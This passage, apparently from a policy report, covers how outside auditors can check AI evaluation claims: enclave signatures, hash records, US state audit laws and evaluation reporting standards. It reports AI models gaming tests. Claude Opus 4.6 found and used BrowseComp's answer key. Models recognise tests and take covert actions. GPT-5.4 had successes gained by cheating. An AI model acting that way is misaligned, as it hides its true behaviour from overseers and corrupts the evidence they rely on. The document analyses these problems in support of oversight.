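3. The developer and the auditor check this record. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. It signs hashes of the model, test code and test cases, and publishes them with the result in a public log.
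6. When customers later use the model in an enclave, the enclave refuses to load weights with a different hash and signs each answer.

According to the paper's text, the signature in step 5 also covers the result. In its pseudocode, however, the enclave signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately, so someone who intercepted the result could attach a different score to a genuine signature. This is easy to fix, but an auditor has to check exactly what a signature covers to catch such gaps.

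Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. The enclave had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times comes from comparing the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.

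The authors expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with protected GPUs. But in 2025, a model couldn't be spread across several protected GPUs, as the largest models must be. Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier proof of concept by Trask and colleagues that also ran a benchmark in enclaves but showed the evaluator the model's architecture.

Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the chip design and an up-to-date list of approved software. Researchers have broken into some protected processors by observing patterns in encrypted memory, sending malicious interrupts, or giving the chip false information about where its memory is. Running the same test on several makers' chips would make a false result harder to produce, but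 a fault in any one of the chips could then expose the weights or the questions.

### Checking a signed record against a claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model Heron scored 63.1% on an auditor's secret test of 500 questions. A useful signed record might contain these items:

| Item | Value | What a reader compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave software | 7c1e… | Hash of the published software, rebuilt from its source code |
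| Model | a94f… | Hash the developer published when it released Heron |
| Test cases and code | e2c8… | Hash the auditor published before the test |
| Settings | One attempt, no tools | The developer's report |
| Counts | 500 asked, 309 correct, 10 unanswered | The announced score |
| Signature | 51d0… | The chip maker's public key |

The signature is valid and all the hashes match, but 309 out of 500 is 61.8%. The developer got 63.1% by leaving out the ten unanswered questions and dividing 309 by 490. An auditor couldn't have found this from a record with only the final percentage.

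The prototype had the same ambiguity. Its model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% if answers the grading software couldn't read are excluded. The test code also skipped any prompt too long for the model. A signature can prove that the enclave ran this code, but readers learn how many prompts it skipped only if the code reports the number.

Readers also can't see the secret questions. The hash shows that the auditor didn't change them after committing to them, but not that they were good questions. When the auditor retires the test, it can publish the questions so anyone can read them and recompute the hash.

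### What a verified run leaves open

A valid proof or signature shows that a particular test was run on a particular model with particular code, but not how the test cases were chosen. A developer could try 20 different samples of 500 tasks and publish a valid proof for the best one. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to the full list of tasks and the sampling rule, then use a public random number to pick the sample, much as Active Site did when it assigned participants to groups.

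Hashes are even less help with human participants. If a trained biologist lies on a screening form, a hash can show that the form hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not whether the answers are true.

A developer can also run the same test six times, publish one valid record and discard the rest. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, every enclave publishes a signed record when it starts, so a start without a result could reveal an abandoned run. But the startup record doesn't identify the model or the test. Keeping the questions secret from the developer offers better protection, because the developer can't rehearse on its own machines and the auditor knows how many times it has supplied the test.

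The tested model may not be the one customers use. A proof or signature for each answer would show which model produced it, but only for the answers that have one. It also has to cover the instructions and filters around the model, since a service might send some prompts to an older model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. A proof covers only the facts its designers included, whereas an MLPerf auditor with access to the machine can investigate anything that looks odd.

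### When models recognise the test

Even if the developer tested the released model exactly as described, the model may behave differently in ordinary use because it recognises tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence of this. During BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key. Anthropic also examined the internal workings of its models and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations.

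Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but doesn't necessarily do so. The best evidence for this effect comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research on covert actions (actions a model hides from its users or developer). The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

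evaluation differential = rate under test conditions − rate in ordinary use.

Suppose a model takes covert actions in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If other evidence indicates that the rate is 20 percentage points lower in tests than in ordinary use, then the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result is genuine.

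Repeating the same test wouldn't reveal how differently a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. To estimate the difference, an auditor would give the same model version similar tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. People who don't know which is which would try to tell them apart. The auditor would then remove possible clues one at a time to see which ones affect the model's behaviour.

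The developer would have to limit its published claims to what this evidence supports. It could still say "The model can do this task" as a statement about what happened in the test. It would have to weaken any claim about how often something happens in ordinary use, and withdraw a claim to be below a safety threshold if the differential reverses it. If nobody can estimate the differential, the developer should say so and treat the claim as weakened.

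The rule is sensible but largely untested. The paper applies it to past cases using published reports and makes no new measurements. The model may also detect clues that people miss, and some tests, such as competition problems, have no realistic equivalent in ordinary use. Developers could also train a model to ignore the known clues without making its behaviour more consistent elsewhere. The audit report would therefore show the original claim beside the restricted one, with the reason for the change, the model version, any excluded cases, and the share of the test that the auditor repeated under ordinary conditions.

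## What laws, accords and reporting standards require of auditors

Most of the AI developers discussed so far could choose whether to let outsiders check their evaluations. Starting in 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require the largest of them to have an independent audit every year. California and New York have similar laws on the most capable models, but neither requires yearly audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

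### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its audit requirement applies to companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

From 2028, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The auditor checks whether the company met these requirements.

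The Act doesn't mention eligibility rules, sampling rules or checkpoints. An auditor who wants to check them has to start from one of its more general requirements.

The company's own framework gives auditors the most direct basis for checking who was tested, because the company must comply with what it publishes. If the framework limits novices to two weeks of laboratory experience, the auditor can ask for the screening forms. If the company promises only to "test whether our models help novices", the auditor has almost nothing to compare the forms with. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, so it has a reason to keep the framework vague.

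The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with the section that contains this ban, so an auditor could reasonably treat the published results as statements to verify. But the ban would not cover OpenAI's scores on 477 of 500 programming tasks or Meta's rating for an unreleased Llama 4 model, unless the company had used them to argue that a model was safe from catastrophic risk.

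The auditor must report "material deviations" from the Act's requirements and explain each one. This is narrower than reporting every deviation from a test plan. Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards if AI help raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points. The company reports a gap of eight points, but some people in the comparison group, which had only the internet, were trained biologists, and without them the gap is 12. An auditor could hardly call the error immaterial, because the corrected gap is above the threshold. If the corrected gap were nine points, the safeguards would stay the same and the auditor might not mention the biologists. The Act doesn't define "material", so auditors will have to decide such cases themselves.

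The audit may also come months after a model's release. The company has to publish its summaries by the day it releases a model, but the audit is annual and is not tied to releases. If a company releases a model in February and its auditor reports in December, customers will have used the model for ten months before anyone outside the company has to check the summary.

### What the auditor can see and what the public gets

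The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. As written, this gives the auditor much better access than METR had in August 2026, when OpenAI chose which transcripts to share. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary if the auditor and the company disagree.

To protect trade secrets or security, the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An expert can still read a risk assessment under these restrictions and form an opinion of it. But matching 150 screening forms with a payroll list is much harder without notes, and recomputing a result requires a copy of the data or a computer on site.

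The Act also doesn't require companies to keep run logs or screening forms. They must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and the unredacted versions of other documents for five years. A company that deletes its logs after three months could therefore have none to show an auditor who arrives after nine. It could prevent this by including a retention period in its framework, which it would then have to follow.

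Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so its drafters presumably expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

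The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, and the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. An auditor who had seen no raw records would have to say so or give a misleading account of the work.

The Act protects certain employees who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, the state agency, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It doesn't list the auditor, so an employee who tells the auditor that some logs are missing may have less protection than one who tells the Attorney General, although the state's general whistleblower law might help. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, at least one of whom says it was over his communication with METR, which suggests that employees will care about this difference.

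### What follows from a false statement

A large developer that makes a prohibited false statement can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it doesn't hire an auditor or breaks its own framework. Even the smallest company subject to the audit requirement earns more than $1 million a day, so bad publicity is likely to be a stronger deterrent than the fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

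A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If a recruiter forged the screening forms for a trial, a company that had checked a sample against university transcripts could probably rely on this defence. A company that had never looked at the forms would find it harder to show that its claim that the participants were "novices" was reasonable. The defence gives companies some reason to check participants' backgrounds.

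The Act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to developers with lower revenue, but its section on penalties lists only large developers. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about the auditors themselves. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would be auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the law, no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

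A developer might still want an audit because it can serve as evidence in a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The court would then need to know what the auditor examined. An audit that never looked at the raw test records would be poor evidence that the tests were sound, even if the auditor was highly qualified.

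The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a company followed the safety framework that California makes it publish, but probably not whether it ran all 500 tasks in a programming benchmark.

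The law's most useful rule for anyone checking an evaluation is that the audit report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If a developer supplied 900 of 1,000 run logs, a registered auditor who knew about the other 100 would have to disclose in the report that they were missing. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

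Auditors must also keep, for at least ten years, the documents that support their results. If someone later disputes a finding, investigators could examine the auditor's copy of the evidence even if the developer has deleted the original.

Some rules became weaker before the bill passed. A California Assembly committee analysis from 2025 describes amendments to "further restrict the revolving door" between auditors and the companies they audit. One draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit, so they can start talks the day after it ends. Another draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final law has no such sentence, though a knowingly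 false report would surely break its requirement of objective and impartial judgement.

The main differences between the three laws are as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Must the auditor check who or what was tested? | Only as part of checking compliance | No | Only if it is within the scope of the audit |
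| What can the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access | No right of access, but the report must describe material gaps |
| What must the auditor or company publish? | Redacted report, including material deviations from the Act | No audit findings | No audit findings |
| What can follow from a false statement? | Fine for a large developer | The auditor could lose its designation | The auditor could lose its registration and face referral to the Attorney General |

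Illinois will require audits from January 2028. California's designation criteria are due that month and its registry opens a year later, so Illinois companies will have to choose their first auditors without help from either.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects more audit requirements to follow. "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit," she told MLex (2026).

### New York, the European Union and the White House

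New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same basic template as the Illinois and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's earlier law and parts of the EU AI Act. These laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. A company can meet a disclosure requirement with a document it wrote itself, even if no auditor has compared that document with the test records.

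The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific about the tests. An appendix to its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An evaluation generally has internal validity if its result can't be explained by something other than what is being tested, such as only one group including trained biologists. It has external validity if the result also holds in the real world, and it is reproducible if others can repeat it and get a similar result.

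A developer could hardly demonstrate all three without describing whom or what it tested and under what conditions, so the code comes closer than the Illinois Act to a rule about evaluation populations. An outside party would still have to check the records for omitted runs.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. A framework for reviewing the most capable systems, linked to an executive order of 2 June 2026, was still unpublished on 9 September, when advocates wrote to President Trump objecting to the confidential process and asking him to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell whether federal reviewers had to check a developer's test conditions or could see its logs.

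OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside assessment in the White House accord later that month. That accord is also voluntary, so a company could break it by withholding records from an assessor without breaking the law. A false statement about the assessment could still be illegal in Illinois if it concerned catastrophic risk.

Companies could eventually comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of the Illinois requirements, but only if the state agency designates it as a substitute. The federal document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so one that provides only for voluntary review wouldn't qualify.

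### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both satisfy the Illinois Act even if one auditor read summaries in a conference room and the other searched the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
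| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For a trial with novices, an AAL-1 auditor might compare the published number of participants with a list from the developer. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the recruiters and look through payment records for people missing from the list. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to rule out that the developer had forged the payment records. That seems very hard to do months after the trial, so the auditor might need to be present from the start of recruitment.

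The Illinois Act doesn't refer to these levels. The auditor's right of access and the required assessment of internal controls could support something like AAL-2, but an audit that accepts the company's summaries without looking further would be closer to AAL-1. A company could describe either as an "independent audit". If auditors stated the level in their reports, readers could tell them apart.

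Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, an auditor could state that a finding holds only for a particular model version and set of safeguards. If the company replaced the model a week later, the finding would automatically lapse. Under the Illinois Act, a finding could stay on the company's website until the next yearly audit without a warning that it might no longer apply.

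The paper also proposes standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It recommends a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which does this for auditors of American listed companies. California's registry would do a small part of that job, since it can remove auditors for misconduct. The state agency may investigate complaints, but the law doesn't require it to inspect audits routinely.

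### What evaluators should report

An auditor can compare a report with the records only if the report contains enough detail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends what outside evaluators should disclose, subject to security and confidentiality. It starts with the claim that a test is meant to support, because the right test conditions depend on it:

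- To show what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare two models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or set of harnesses for both.
- To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount.

The playbook gives examples of how much test conditions affect results. The UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the largest budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six when METR stopped counting successes the model had achieved by cheating.

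OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. If a hacking attempt costs $20 and succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average and pays $1,000 per success. A report that gave only the 2% could make the model seem harmless, although many criminals could afford $1,000.

The best-practice document that the international network published in July 2026 focuses more on how evaluators make their choices. It recommends that they document which test items they include, how they write the prompts and how they score the answers. If they adjust the test along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also compare automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

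The two documents cover different parts of what an auditor needs:

| Information | OpenAI's playbook | The international network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Not covered | Trials of AI help for people are out of scope |
| Test cases | Enough detail to show what the tasks test | The items included and what each benchmark claims to measure |
| Exclusions | Answers affected by refusals, and successes disqualified for cheating | Aspects of the measured skill that the test leaves out |
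| Test conditions | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget | Prompts, model settings and scoring |
| Changes | Changes of harness between evaluations | Each change to the test, with its reason and effect |

Neither has rules for reporting on human participants, although the results of uplift trials depend on who took part. The international network refers readers to guidance from RAND, a research organisation. Medical researchers already have a reporting checklist that covers eligibility, losses and exclusions, and AI developers could adopt most of it before they have their own standard.

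The playbook also doesn't ask evaluators to list every run they started. It lists "attempts", but as part of the budget for a task, so a reader might not learn about discarded runs of the whole test.

OpenAI wrote these recommendations for outside evaluators and doesn't commit to following them in its own reports. It also has a commercial interest in one of them, which asks evaluators to test its models with at least Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. Using Codex makes sense when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities, but in a product comparison it could make OpenAI's models look better than they are.

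STREAM is a standard for developers' own reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The 2025 comparison of three developers' reports used this standard. Each company left out details that at least one competitor had published, so each could probably have disclosed more.

### The dispute over access, money and standards

Supporters of stronger audits argue that developers still control too much of the process. Brundage and colleagues write that companies can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Rob Ellerveld, who leads the Transparency Coalition, spoke in favour of AB 1405 and compared AI audits with audited financial statements. He called the bill "a good first step", according to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings.

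Funding is a harder problem than access. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website, cites the roughly $400,000 of free credits that OpenAI provided for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Few non-profits could pay that much themselves, but an auditor that depends on the developer's credits may hesitate to ask for more after a critical finding.

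The new laws allow developers to pay their own auditors. Illinois and SB 813 prohibit only payments that depend on the result, and AB 1405 permits reasonable fees. This prevents the crudest kind of influence, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns each of them an auditor. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so collecting the money would not require a new kind of fee.

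Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since run logs can contain trade secrets or instructions for cyberattacks, and every extra copy increases the risk of a leak. The restrictions on copying and note-taking in Illinois reflect these concerns. These concerns justify letting an auditor read sensitive logs only on site, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold facts such as how many people a trial excluded or how many times a test ran, because publishing those numbers would reveal very little about how the model works.

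Other critics doubt that auditors are ready. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and professional frameworks. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

The final laws only partly address her point. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which requires little of them if no such standards exist. Illinois's law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final version has no commission, and the agency will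 instead consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Bennett's objection is strongest for audits that judge whether a model is safe, because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. It is much weaker for audits that check whether a test took place as described. Accountants and clinical monitors have long compared reports with records, and an auditor can notice that ten participants are missing without a theory of AI risk. States could require these simpler checks now and wait to require safety judgements until standards improve.

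Many of the people calling for audits would also benefit from them. The assurance levels paper lists evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but a company that sells insurance, testing or certification could gain customers if audits became routine. The paper says its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it or speak for their employers.

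The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, another organisation on that list, as the bill's source, meaning the group that proposed it. AB 1405 gives accountancy firms an advantage because licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules instead of the law's own requirements on independence and reports. Those rules are well tested for company accounts, but they don't cover how to recognise a model that cheated on its test. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to assign people with the necessary expertise, while the equivalent rule for accountants is a general duty of professional competence. A developer that hires an accountancy firm should therefore ask who will read the run logs.
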